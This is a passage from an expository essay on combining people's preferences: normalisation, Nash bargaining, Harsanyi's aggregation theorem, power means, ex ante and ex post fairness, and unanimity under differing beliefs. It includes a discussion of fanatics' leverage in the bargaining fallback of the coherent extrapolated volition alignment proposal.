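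Range normalisation gives Bob one vote, but it inflates weak preferences. Suppose we somehow knew that a street lamp would make two neighbours better off by 0.1 each and a third, who sleeps beside it, worse off by 10. After normalisation over these two options, each neighbour's utilities differ by 1, so the lamp wins by two votes to one. Variance normalisation gives the same result. Both methods give full weight to a neighbour who is almost indifferent, though a completely indifferent one gets none. Anyone who uses a normalised sum should at least list the weight 1/sᵢ that it assigns to each person, since both Bob and the nearly indifferent neighbour would stand out.

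### Bargaining from a fallback

In 1950 the American mathematician John Nash proposed a rule that doesn't require a common unit. It selects the outcome with the highest product of everyone's gains over the fallback, which is what happens if talks fail. Multiplying Ann's utilities by 5 multiplies every product by 5, so the ranking of outcomes stays the same. The choice of outcome now depends heavily on the zero point, which is set by the fallback and didn't matter when utilities were summed.

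If Ann and Ben both get 0 when talks fail, C gives the highest product of gains, 36, even when lotteries are allowed. If Ann instead gets 5 when talks fail, C gives her a gain of only 1 and its product falls to 6. The best choice is then a lottery that gives C with a probability of 62.5 per cent and A otherwise. Ann's expected utility is 7.5 and Ben's is 3.75, so the product of their gains is 2.5 × 3.75, or about 9.4.

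Ann can also benefit by making Ben's fallback worse. Suppose her own fallback is 0, but she can reduce Ben's to −10 if they fail to agree. The product is then highest for a lottery between A and C that gives her about 8.3 and Ben 2.5. She gets 2.3 more than under C, even though her own fallback is no better and she never carries out the threat.

*Intertheoretic utility comparison* classes Nash's rule as a collective normalisation, meaning that each person's scale may depend on the other people's utilities. Near the chosen outcome, the rule works like a sum in which each person's weight is 1 divided by their gain over their fallback. When Ann can count on 5, the weights are 1/2.5 for her and 1/3.75 for Ben. If the outcome moves further from A towards C, she loses 4 units for every 6 that he gains, and the weighted loss and gain are equal. Using Nash's rule therefore means choosing a fallback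 for each person instead of a unit.

### A parliament with a random fallback

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed a goal for a very advanced AI, called coherent extrapolated volition, that relies on bargaining of this kind. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains that the AI would act on the wishes most people would share if they knew what it knew, could consider all the arguments and understood themselves better.

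For the remaining disagreements, Arbital suggests using a parliament that the philosopher Nick Bostrom designed for moral theories. Delegates can use much of their influence on the questions they care about most. A small group strongly opposed to cruelty to animals should then be able to prevent it, since few others would gain much from allowing it.

The delegates bargain and vote as if a random ballot would decide the outcome, although no such ballot does. Their fallback if they can't agree is therefore whatever a randomly chosen person wants. A majority can't be certain of winning on those terms, so it has a reason to compromise.

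Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, pointed out that this fallback rewards people who want to hurt others. Take 99 ordinary people who would each get 1 from an outcome that any of them would choose, and one fanatic who would impose −H on each of them. If talks fail, each ordinary person expects

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−H) = 0.99 − 0.01H.

| H | Value of the fallback | Most that each would give up to avoid it |
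|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 100 | −0.01 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | −9.01 | 10.01 |

The fanatic can demand more when the punishment he has in mind is worse. If getting nothing has a value of 0, then at H = 100 the ordinary people would rather get nothing than let talks fail, so he can demand everything they have. At H = 1,000 they would accept serious harm, as long as its value was above −9.01.

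The fanatic must also prefer the deal to the fallback. If he values the ordinary outcome at 0 and the full punishment at 1, the fallback is worth 0.01 to him, so he gains from any certain concession that he values at more than 0.01. Cederborg assumes that the fanatics would trade a small chance of the greatest punishment for a large chance of a lesser one. If the fanatic's utility fell by exactly as much as the others' rose, no deal could be better than the fallback for both sides.

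No normalisation solves this problem. The calculation uses only each person's own preferences between lotteries, so each ordinary person would give up at most a hundredth of the distance from 1 to −H, whatever the unit.

### Proposed repairs

One fix is to drop the random ballot and count the votes. The fanatic then loses his leverage, but Cederborg objects that a united majority of 51 per cent could do anything it liked to the other 49, even if it barely cared about doing it.

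Another proposal is to keep the random ballot but let delegates vote only for changes that harm nobody, so the fanatic could no longer threaten punishment. Cederborg objects in a 2025 post that, among billions of people, anything a powerful AI might do will make somebody worse off, so the rule would permit nothing.

A commenter on the post disagreed and gave an example with nine heretics, one fanatic and a button that makes up to 20 cakes. The fanatic gains one unit of utility for each cake he gets and loses one for each cake a heretic gets. If he gets eleven cakes and each heretic gets one, he gains 11 − 9 = 2 and each heretic gains 1. The commenter conceded that this division is unfair, but thought that improvements like this exist whenever the gains from a deal outweigh people's wish to see others do badly; fanatics and heretics already trade with each other.

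Cederborg replied with the example of a believer whom no amount of cake can compensate. This man believes that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics, and that a world whose fate depends on an AI that neglects this duty is worse than a world without such an AI. Together, he and one heretic who objects to being punished rule out every option. Cederborg argued that the moral ideas involved, such as a duty to punish wrongdoers, are common.

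The commenters doubted that such a view would survive full knowledge and reflection. They also suggested ways around it, such as an AI that cannot punish anyone and so has no duty to, or many AIs of human ability, none of which decides the fate of the world. One commenter still saw a 20 per cent chance that no harmless improvement exists, and thought this was enough to justify more research.

The disagreement is partly about how rare such people are. If each person independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of being beyond compensation, the chance that a population of eight billion contains no such person is about 0.03 per cent. At one in a hundred billion, it is about 92 per cent. Nobody could distinguish these rates with a survey, and extrapolation might change them. A rule that gives everyone a veto therefore depends on facts about a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

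In a 2023 post, Cederborg suggested a different fix, in which the AI ignores any preference about a person unless it expresses concern for that person's wellbeing or that person would approve of counting it. This removes the fanatic's threat. In 2025 Cederborg argued that an AI with this kind of protection no longer does what the group wants. His example is Dave, who likes to crack his knuckles and wants to go on liking it, while everyone else wants him changed. An AI that protects individuals would leave Dave alone, against the group's wishes. Cederborg chooses to protect individuals, and considers such protection necessary but not sufficient. The rule also requires a way to tell which preferences are about a person, because a preference that isn't explicitly about Dave, such as wanting to cover all farmland with a monument, would still starve him if the AI acted on it.

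Yudkowsky accepted the criticism of the random fallback. In a note he added to Arbital's page in 2023, he calculates that if 1 per cent of people would genuinely prefer to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, they "can steal the entire future". He calls this more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. He also says that anyone who can't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to carry out the proposal.

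His note doesn't settle which fallback to use instead. If the fallback is a world without the AI, the fanatic can't threaten anyone, but under a rule that requires everyone's agreement he can still block any plan. If the fallback is whatever the majority wants, 51 people in the example could leave the other 49 with nothing to bargain with. It is still an open question whether some other fallback would give threats no leverage without giving each person a veto or a narrow majority complete control.

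## Choosing between a weighted sum and a nonlinear rule

With everyone's utilities on a common scale, we still have to decide how to combine them. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, argued for adding them up. His theorem rests on the following premises:

- Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- The group also ranks lotteries by expected utility, with a utility function of its own.
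- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

The first two premises leave open what the group's utility depends on, so it could still be the minimum or the product of people's utilities. Adding the third leaves only a weighted sum. As Mongin (1994) states the result, the group's utility is

u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b,

where u₁ to uₙ are the individual utilities and the a's and b are constants.

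### Why the utilities must add up

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs little mathematics, and we can follow its steps with Ann and Ben. Let W(x, y) be the group's utility when Ann has x and Ben has y, and set W(0, 0) to 0. One lottery gives (6, 6) or (0, 0) with equal chance. Another gives (6, 0) or (0, 6) with equal chance. Ann expects 3 from either lottery and so does Ben, so both are indifferent, and the group must be too. This means that

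W(6, 6) = W(6, 0) + W(0, 6).

The group must also be indifferent between (6, 0) and a lottery that gives (10, 0) with a probability of 60 per cent and (0, 0) otherwise, because Ann expects 6 from each and Ben always gets 0. So W(6, 0) = 0.6 × W(10, 0), and the same argument for Ben gives W(0, 6) = 0.6 × W(0, 10). If we write W(10, 0) as 10a and W(0, 10) as 10b, then W(6, 6) = 6a + 6b, and in general W(x, y) = ax + by. The minimum fails the equation for W(6, 6), since it gives 6 on the left and 0 on the right.

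This proof assumes that any result for Ann can occur together with any result for Ben. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi relied on this assumption without stating it. Later proofs don't need it, but without it the weights may not be unique. The indifference premise also allows zero or negative weights. To make every weight positive, we must also require that the group prefers a lottery that is better for someone and worse for nobody.

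The theorem doesn't determine which weights to use. Mononen points out in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that the weights can't be separated from the utilities. We therefore still have to choose a scale.

### An AI that everyone would overrule

Alex Mennen, in *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, applies the theorem to an AI that acts for a whole population. He replaces the indifference premise with two others: the AI must prefer one option to another whenever everyone does, and there must be at least one pair of options where everyone strictly prefers the same one.

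These two imply Harsanyi's premise. Suppose everyone is indifferent between X and Y, and everyone prefers G to H. One lottery gives G with a small probability and X otherwise, and another gives H with the same probability and Y otherwise. Everyone prefers the first lottery, so the AI must prefer it too, however small the probability is. The AI therefore can't prefer Y to X. Swapping X and Y shows that it can't prefer X to Y either.

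An AI that maximises expected utility, but not a weighted sum of people's utilities, can therefore choose something that everyone opposes. Mennen says that readers who dislike adding utilities should learn to like it.

A commenter on his post gives a case without lotteries. Alice values a cure for prostate cancer at 10 and one for breast cancer at 15, and Bob values them at 100 and 150. Both would rather cure breast cancer. But if the AI counts Bob's view double on prostate cancer and Alice's double on breast cancer, because each knows more people at risk or is at risk themselves, the totals are 10 + 200 = 210 for prostate cancer and 30 + 150 = 180 for breast cancer. Each weight looks sensible by itself, but because the weights change between options, the AI funds the cure that both Alice and Bob rank second.

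Other commenters asked how likely such cases are and how much would be lost in them. The theorem shows only that a bad choice exists somewhere among all possible lotteries, but we can work out both answers for a particular rule and list of options.

### Power means

The power mean of n people's utilities is

M = ((u₁ᵖ + u₂ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p).

At p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low utilities count for more, and the result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0 and the minimum as p goes to minus infinity. An outcome that gives everyone the same utility scores that utility, whatever the value of p.

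Suppose C is unavailable, so the options are A (10, 0), B (0, 10) and D (4, 4). D scores 4 whatever p is. For any p above 0, A and B each score 10 × (1/2)^(1/p). If we score each outcome separately and give a lottery the average of its outcomes' scores, a coin toss between A and B scores the same as A or B alone.

| p | Score of A, B and the toss | Highest-scoring choice | Most that each person could lose |
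|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 5 | A, B or the toss | 0 |
| 0.9 | 4.6 | A, B or the toss | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 4.2 | A, B or the toss | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | D | 2.5 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0 | D | 5 |
| Minimum | 0 | D | 5 |

The toss gives each person an expected utility of 5, so both prefer it to D. The rule selects D anyway whenever 10 × (1/2)^(1/p) is less than 4, which happens for every p below ln 2/ln 2.5, or about 0.76.

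Values of p between 0.76 and 1 pass this test only because D is bad enough. At p = 0.9, the rule would rank an equal outcome of (4.7, 4.7) above the toss, although both people would prefer the toss. The last column gives the upper limit of this loss across equal outcomes. Values above 1 lead to the opposite mistake. At p = 2, A and B score about 7.1, so the rule would rank the toss above C (6, 6), although each person expects only 5 from the toss.

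We might add an instruction to do whatever everyone prefers. The minimum would still rank D above both A and B, but the instruction would put the toss between A and B above D. Nobody who maximises expected utility can have these preferences, because a lottery's expected utility is never higher than the utility of its best prize. The repaired rule respects unanimity here but violates Harsanyi's second premise.

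Power means also depend on where the utility scale starts. If we add 20 to everyone's utilities, A becomes (30, 20) and D becomes (24, 24). At p = 1/2, A now scores about 24.7 and beats D, although Ann and Ben would make the same choices as before. Anyone who proposes a value of p therefore has to say what a utility of zero means, which isn't necessary for a sum.

Researchers who train AI models have started to use these rules. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe methods that maximise either the lowest objective score or a weighted power mean of the scores. Doing this directly takes a lot of computation, so they solve a series of weighted-sum problems instead. They also developed a method that produces a small set of models, which between them do nearly as well as possible under a wide range of rules, so that people can compare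 the results before choosing a value of p. With any of these methods, we need to know whether the power mean applies to the scores of each single answer or to each person's average score over many answers. Applying it to single answers can lead to the same mistake as choosing D, even without a coin toss.

### The same failure over many decisions

Suppose Ann and Ben choose between A, B and D a hundred times, and each cares only about their own total. The minimum, applied to each decision separately, selects D every time, as does the power mean with p = 1/2. Ann and Ben then end up with 400 each, whereas they would have 500 each if they alternated between A and B.

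If we apply the rule to the totals, the problem goes away, because (500, 500) scores higher than (400, 400) at any p. With 99 decisions, a smaller version of the problem returns under the minimum. The best plan is to choose A 49 times, B 49 times and D once, which gives each person 494. Both would prefer to replace D with a coin toss between A and B, which would give them 495 on average. Each person now loses one unit in total instead of one unit per decision.

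A rule that works on totals needs a record of past choices and a forecast of future ones. It can select B today because it selected A yesterday. But if the group breaks up after choosing A, Ben is left with nothing, and the result scores lower under the rule than D would have.

### Judging people's prospects

We can also keep a nonlinear rule and apply it to each person's expected utility. The coin toss then counts as (5, 5), scores 5 at every p, and beats D. This kind of rule is ex ante, because it evaluates people's prospects before the outcome is known. The rules in the table of power means are ex post, because they score each final outcome and average the scores. Mongin and Pivato (2016) explain that a group can satisfy both approaches when the probabilities are given, but not in general when people have to form their own. Harsanyi's theorem shows that satisfying both requires a weighted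 sum.

An ex ante power mean respects unanimity, because it rises whenever everyone's expected utility rises. But for any p below 1, it scores the toss higher than either of its possible outcomes. If the coin lands on A, then under the minimum A scores 0 and a fresh toss scores 5, so the rule favours tossing again, and it will do so after every toss. If they can't toss again, the rule ranks D, which scores 4, above A, so Ann and Ben get the outcome they tossed the coin to avoid.

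The case for valuing the toss in this way goes back to *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (Diamond, 1967), a comment on Harsanyi's article. Suppose a single prize is worth 1 to whoever gets it. Harsanyi's sum is 1 whether we give the prize to Ann or toss a coin between her and Ben, so the group must be indifferent. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gave Ben a chance. He concluded that a group need not maximise expected utility, even if every member does.

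*Assessing risky social decisions* (Fleurbaey, 2006) sets out the conflict with three ways of using a coin. The pairs below give Ann's utility, then Ben's.

| Plan | Heads | Tails | Expected sum | Expected minimum (ex post) | Minimum of expected utilities (ex ante) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Ann the prize | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss for the prize | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Prizes for both or neither | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

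Many people feel that the plans get better from top to bottom. Tossing for the prize is fairer than giving it to Ann, and prizes for both or neither offer the same chances without leaving one person worse off than the other. The sum gives all the plans the same score, and each version of the minimum reflects only one of the two improvements. One proposal in the literature adds an ex ante score to an ex post score. That would give the intuitive order, but if both scores were minimums, it would also keep a weaker form of the preference for tossing again.

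### Replies to Diamond

Harsanyi defended his premises by arguing that the principles of rational choice apply to decisions for a society just as they do to decisions for oneself. The economist Peter Hammond supported him by arguing that if a coin toss is always fairer than its result, it is always fairer to toss again, which is absurd.

Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal answered that the group may take the past into account. Once Ben has had his chance, fairness no longer requires another toss. This is how people normally treat a coin toss, and it removes the absurdity. The drawback is that two groups facing identical options may have to choose differently because of what happened earlier. Fleurbaey points out that we could instead include the history in the outcomes, so that "Ann has the prize after a fair toss" and "Ann has the prize as a favour" count as different results. This saves expected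 utility theory, but the theory then rules out very little, since almost any pattern of choices could be made consistent with it by describing the outcomes suitably.

Without such a description, the conflict is hard to avoid. *Fairness, risk preferences and independence* shows that even very weak forms of Diamond's fairness contradict the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, if X is better than Y, then a chance of X, with some third option Z otherwise, is better than the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise.

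The discussion under Mennen's post contains a version of Diamond's case for AI. One agent wants 90 per cent of the universe turned into paperclips, and another wants 90 per cent turned into staples. If they fight, each has a 30 per cent chance of winning. An AI that leaves neither of them worse off has to prefer a fair lottery between paperclips and staples to either outcome for certain, so it can't be maximising expected utility. One suggested solution was to toss a coin first and then build an AI that maximises whichever utility function the coin selects. That AI has no reason to toss again, and each agent has a 50 per cent chance of getting its preferred outcome. The commenter who raised the problem accepted that this works but found it unsatisfying, because the agents have to work out the compromise themselves and the AI doesn't embody what they jointly want.

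Fleurbaey defends the ex post side by asking what an all-knowing judge would do. If a device already has the winner's name printed on it, an impartial judge sees one winner and one loser whether the name is "Ann" or "Ben". She therefore has no reason to care whether anybody can read it. A coin is similar, since how it lands depends on how somebody throws it. On this view the toss has no value of its own, though it guarantees that Ann didn't win for being, in his example, "the niece of the king's butler". He adds that hope may improve part of a person's life, which would give even an ex post rule a reason to prefer the toss.

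The same argument leads Fleurbaey to reject unanimity about lotteries. A judge who cared enough about equality to rank D above both A and B would choose D if she knew the coin would land on heads, and also if she knew it would land on tails. So, he would say, she should choose D even without knowing how the coin will land. He proves that no rule can treat people alike, follow the all-knowing judge, respect unanimity and favour equality even minimally, all at once, and he chooses to give up unanimity.

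Ann and Ben could answer that they know one of them will lose and still prefer the toss. If the judge told them the result in advance, the loser would want D, but the winner would want to keep the result of the toss. Sharing the judge's knowledge would therefore end their agreement on the toss without producing agreement on D, and the case for D would still depend on the judge's own view of inequality.

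The choice between ex ante and ex post rules also matters when lives are at stake. Suppose a trapped miner has a 90 per cent chance of dying, and a rescue would cut it to 40 per cent. The same money spent on road safety would cut the risk for each of 10,000 drivers from 10 in 100,000 to 4 in 100,000. The rescue saves 0.5 lives on average and the road scheme saves 0.6. If living counts as 1 and dying as 0, maximising the sum favours the road scheme. Maximising the minimum expected utility favours the rescue, which raises the miner's expected utility from 0.1 to 0.6. Fleurbaey suggests that this is largely why people are so much more willing to pay for rescue than for prevention, which the economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968.

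### Whether utilities already include equality

Mennen argues that we value equality because people are risk averse, and that their utilities already reflect this. The running example fits his argument if each person's utility is the square root of their income in thousands. A then gives Ann 100,000 and Ben nothing, C gives each of them 36,000, and D gives each 16,000. Summing utilities ranks C above A, although C provides 28,000 less in total. A rule that takes the square root of each utility before summing counts the same risk aversion twice. It ranks 16,000 each above a coin toss for 100,000, although both people would prefer the toss to any certain amount below 25,000.

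This reply works well against people who treat utility as if it were money, but less well against someone who thinks that inequality is worse than risk. Ann may reasonably take a gamble and lose, since the chance of winning was hers, but under A, Ben loses and someone else wins. To give his loss extra weight for that reason, we have to drop one of Harsanyi's premises. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list philosophers and economists who accept unanimity for sure outcomes but reject it for lotteries, and others, such as Diamond, who reject expected utility for the group.

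A less drastic way to give priority to the worse off is to distinguish utility from well-being. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people with a well-being of 5 each have a total utility of about 4.5. If one has 10 and the other 0, the total is about 3.2. The sum of utilities then favours equality of well-being to the same degree that each person is cautious about risks to their own. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk see this link between risk and inequality as the theorem's lasting importance. An awkward consequence is that if the group is also impartial between people, everyone's utility must depend on well-being in the same way, so nobody can be more or less cautious about their own well-being than anyone else.

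For this reason, Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi hadn't established utilitarianism, which adds up well-being. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, replies that before decision theory nobody had fixed what a given quantity of well-being was, so Harsanyi was free to define it through lotteries. Similarly, whether one box is "twice the size" of another depends on whether size means height or volume. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) answer Sen differently. They assume that a separate utilitarian ranking of sure outcomes can be extended to lotteries in a way that satisfies the theorem's conditions, then show that anyone else who satisfies those conditions ranks outcomes by a weighted version of the same sum. Whoever is right, Ann and Ben still prefer the toss to D, because that preference doesn't depend on what their utilities measure.

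### The utility monster

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gains so much more utility from resources than anyone else that maximising the sum of utilities would give it everything. Suppose Ann and the monster share 100 units of food, and each unit adds 1 to Ann's utility if she gets it or 10 to the monster's if it does.

| Rule | Ann's food | Monster's food | Utilities (Ann, monster) |
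|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 100 | 0, 1,000 |
| Sum, monster's weight 1/20 | 100 | 0 | 100, 0 |
| Product | 50 | 50 | 50, 500 |
| Minimum | 91 | 9 | 91, 91 |

One reply under Mennen's post is to give the monster a small weight. In this example that only changes who gets everything. At a weight of exactly 1/10, every division gives the same weighted sum, so an equal division is no better than any other. A small weight works better when each extra unit of food adds less utility than the one before. If Ann's utility is the square root of her food and the monster's is ten times the square root of its own, maximising the unweighted sum leaves Ann with about one unit, while giving the monster a weight of 1/10 leaves each of them with 50.

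Someone has to choose that weight, and a person in severe pain may look like a monster in the data. Giving them a tenth of the usual weight would protect everyone else's share, but they would lose their medicine. The minimum is vulnerable to a different kind of monster, a person whose utility hardly rises whatever they get. If Ben needed 99 units to reach the level that Ann reaches with one, maximising the minimum would give him 99.

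Balter and Schweizer (2021), in *Robust Decisions for Heterogeneous Agents via Certainty Equivalents*, avoid comparing people's tastes for money. Their planner makes investment decisions for many people, as a pension fund does. For each person, the planner finds the certain amount that is as good as the risky investment. For example, someone whose utility is the square root of money would accept 25 in place of an even chance of 100 or nothing. If this person claimed to enjoy money ten times as much, the amount would still be 25. The planner then applies a concave function to these amounts and averages the results, which makes this an ex ante rule that favours equality.

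As the planner's aversion to inequality grows without limit, the most cautious person's preferences come to determine the choice for everybody, because that person always values a risky option at the lowest certain sum. With a logarithmic function and the paper's model of investment returns, the planner also avoids changing plans halfway, a common problem for rules that depart from expected utility. The method needs a good such as money, which everyone wants more of and which can be measured in the same units whoever receives it. People who disagree about a candidate or a chatbot's reply may have no such common measure for their preferences.

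## Deciding when unanimous approval should count

Harsanyi's theorem requires the group to follow any preference between lotteries that everyone shares, and it assumes that everyone agrees on the odds. Many real decisions have no agreed odds. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1, losing and dying at −5, and calling the duel off at 0. A man who wins with probability p has an expected value of p − 5(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 5/6 (about 0.83). If each believes his probability of winning is 0.9, each expects 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and wants to fight.

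Only one of them can win, so their utilities will add up to 1 − 5 = −4 whoever wins. No single belief about who will win would make both men want to fight, and at even odds each would expect −2. They agree only because their beliefs contradict each other, so at least one of them is overconfident. Gilboa and his co-authors argue that society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, though they don't argue that it shouldn't take place.

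Ann and Ben could make the same mistake. Outcome A gives Ann 10 and Ben 0, B gives Ann 0 and Ben 10, and C gives them 6 each. If they agree on the odds, no lottery over these outcomes is better for both than C. Suppose they can also go to court, where a judge will choose A or B, and each is 90 per cent sure of winning. Each expects 9 from the court, so both turn down C. If we follow their wishes, the total will be 10 instead of 12, whoever wins.

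### Agreement for opposite reasons

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) calls unanimity spurious when people share a preference but have conflicting reasons for it. In his main example, a poor country with old traditions of craft and farming could build a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some of its people expect the bridge to bring in a great many foreign products and techniques, and hope these will end a way of life they consider backward. The rest expect only a little more trade, and want the bridge because it will make life more convenient without changing it. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin argues that an international organisation shouldn't use this agreement to justify funding it.

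He starts from the claim that whoever judges for the group needs reasons. A preference alone isn't a reason, since someone may prefer to keep smoking when stopping would be better for them. The judge must therefore look at people's own reasons, and here those conflict. The conflict doesn't give the judge a reason to oppose the bridge either.

One might reply that a country is entitled to build a bridge that all its people want, but Mongin treats this as a separate principle about who has the right to decide. A unanimous vote can give a government the authority to build the bridge without showing that the bridge is a good idea.

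Differences in taste are less of a problem than differences in belief. If Ann swaps her apples for Ben's pears because she likes pears more, neither is wrong about anything. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) contrasts this kind of trade with trade based on incompatible beliefs, where somebody may be mistaken.

### How little disagreement it takes

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) and Mongin (1995) proved that respecting unanimity leads to dictatorship when people's beliefs differ. In Mongin's version, each person maximises expected utility using their own probabilities, and so does a planner who judges for the group. The planner must also prefer whatever everyone prefers. Under some technical conditions, the planner's probabilities or utilities must match one person's. No such planner can exist if the planner must also be indifferent whenever everyone is,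 and must prefer X to Y whenever at least one person does and nobody prefers Y.

A bet shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose Ann thinks a horse has a 51 per cent chance of winning and Ben thinks it has 49 per cent. Ann gains 100 units of utility from Ben if it wins, and he gains 100 from her if it loses, so each expects to gain 2. With a fee of 1 each, both still want the bet, although it is certain to lower their total utility by 2. A planner who maximises the sum must reject the bet, whatever she believes about the horse, while a planner who respects unanimity must accept it. If the planner gives Ann and Ben different weights, we can rescale their stakes and fees to produce the same conflict, unless one of them has no weight at all.

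If Ann put the horse's chance of winning at 90 per cent and Ben put it at 80, both would expect it to win. But they could bet on the horse winning and a fair wheel stopping in a section that covers 60 per cent of its rim. Ann would put the chance of both happening at 54 per cent and Ben at 48, so they would again want opposite sides of an even bet. Mongin shows that any difference in beliefs can produce such disagreements, because the standard theory lets us divide events as finely as we like.

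The loss grows with the stakes. With a million units at stake in the original bet, Ann and Ben would each expect to gain 20,000 and would pay any fee below that. An optimiser that looked for changes everyone wants could therefore select the most wasteful bets.

The problem can disappear when people's beliefs are vague. In one model, each person has a range of plausible probabilities, and ranks X at least as high as Y only if X does at least as well under all of them. Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that a planner in this model can respect unanimity and give weight to everyone's preferences, as long as at least one belief is plausible to all. If Ann's range is 40 to 60 per cent and Ben's is 50 to 70, the planner can use the probabilities from 50 to 60.

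Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows that this solution is fragile. He lets people find some beliefs more plausible than others, by giving each belief q a penalty c(q). The most plausible beliefs have a penalty of zero. A person ranks X at least as high as Y if, for every q,

expected utility of X under q + c(q) ≥ expected utility of Y under q.

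X may therefore do slightly worse than Y under a belief the person finds less plausible. Nakamura proves that the planner's penalty for each belief must be at least as large as each person's penalty multiplied by that person's weight. The planner must give some belief a penalty of zero, so everyone with a positive weight must too. If Ann finds 50 per cent most plausible and Ben finds 51 per cent most plausible, the planner must give one of them zero weight, however similar their other views are. The theorem assumes that utilities have no upper or lower limit and that, for each person, there are two outcomes between which only that person has a preference.

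### Narrower tests of unanimity

According to Mongin, most writers respond to the impossibility by giving up unanimity and keeping a planner who maximises expected utility. A less drastic response is to respect unanimity only in some cases. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler respect it only when everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. They prove that the planner's utility must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities, and her belief a weighted sum of their beliefs, with weights that add up to 1. If the duellists' beliefs get equal weight, the planner gives each man a 50 per cent chance of winning, and expects the duel to leave each of them worse off by 2.

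Under the no-betting test of Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, a unanimous preference counts if a single belief could justify it for everyone. Ann and Ben's preference for the court over C fails because each would need a better than 60 per cent chance of winning, and no single belief can give both of them that. Their preference for the court over D (4, 4) passes because a belief that Ann's chance of winning is between 40 and 60 per cent would justify it for both, even though neither of them holds such a belief.

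Mongin considers a stricter test, on which people must agree about both the probabilities and the ranking of the possible results.

| What both people prefer | Agreed odds | No betting | Mongin's stricter test | Option with the higher sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duel over no duel | Fails | Fails | Fails | No duel |
| Court over C, each 90% sure of winning | Fails | Fails | Fails | C |
| Court over D, each 90% sure of winning | Fails | Passes | Fails | Court |
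| Fair coin toss between A and B over D | Passes | Passes | Fails | Coin toss |

The last row suggests that the strictest test rejects too much. Ann hopes for A and Ben hopes for B, but neither is mistaken about the coin, and both do better in expectation than under D.

Agreement about probabilities can itself mislead. Mongin describes an urn with a few white balls, say 10 per cent, and many black ones. Ann and Ben each draw a ball in private and put it back. We then ask each of them how likely it is that the total number of white balls drawn is even. If Ann drew white, the total is even only if Ben did too, so she says 10 per cent. If she drew black, she says 90 per cent. Ben reasons the same way. When both say 10 per cent, both must have drawn white, so the total is certainly even. Averaging their answers still gives 10 per cent, although both would change to 100 per cent if they heard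 each other's answers.

*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes a related objection to the agreed-odds test, which can require the planner to follow a preference that everyone would give up after sharing what they know. In the urn example, Ann and Ben would both refuse a bet at 50-50 odds that the total is even, and they agree on the odds, so under the test the planner must refuse too. The paper adds that a planner who knows people's beliefs well enough to apply the test can already pool their information. Ann and Ben have each ruled out having drawn a black ball, so the planner can conclude that both balls are white. It therefore makes sense to have people share their information before counting their agreement.

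Agreement can also be spurious when people share the same range of beliefs. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, consider people who may be too unsure to rank two options. The paper starts from the principle that a group shouldn't consider X at least as good as Y if none of its members does. In its example, a reform gives one politician 30 in state 1 and −70 in state 2, and another the reverse. The status quo gives both 0. Both politicians think state 1 has a probability between 20 and 80 per cent.

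The first politician would gain 10 from the reform if the probability were 80 per cent, and the second would gain 10 if it were 20 per cent. So neither can say that the status quo is at least as good, and under the principle the group can't say so either. But the reform lowers their total by 40 in both states. Kurata and Nakamura prove that under this principle the planner can count more than one person's utilities only if those people share a single exact belief.

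They avoid this result by applying the principle only when people have no conflict of taste over the relevant outcomes. Suppose the reform gives both politicians 30 in state 1 and −70 in state 2, so it is worthwhile if the probability of state 1 is above 70 per cent. One politician puts that probability at 60 to 80 per cent and the other at 20 to 30, so neither is sure that the reform is at least as good as the status quo. An earlier rule by Danan and colleagues would have let the group settle on 80 per cent and adopt the reform. For each pair of beliefs, one from each politician, Kurata and Nakamura's rule requires the group to keep some weighted average of the two. Any average of 60 and 30 per cent is below 70, so the group must keep a belief under which the reform does worse than the status quo.

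The principle is easier to satisfy when people all agree on the odds but are unsure of their own tastes. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, find that the planner can then follow it without making anyone a dictator.

### Equal risks and shared disasters

Even if people agree on the odds and have no reason to bet against each other, their approval may leave out something that matters to the group. Suppose 1,000 people each face a 1 per cent risk of death, with living counted as 1 and dying as 0. Each person's expected utility is 0.99 and the sum is 990, however the risks are related. But the number of people who die together can vary greatly depending on how the risks are related.

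| How the risk works | Expected deaths | Chance that nobody dies | Expected squared deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people, drawn by lot, die | 10 | 0 | 100 |
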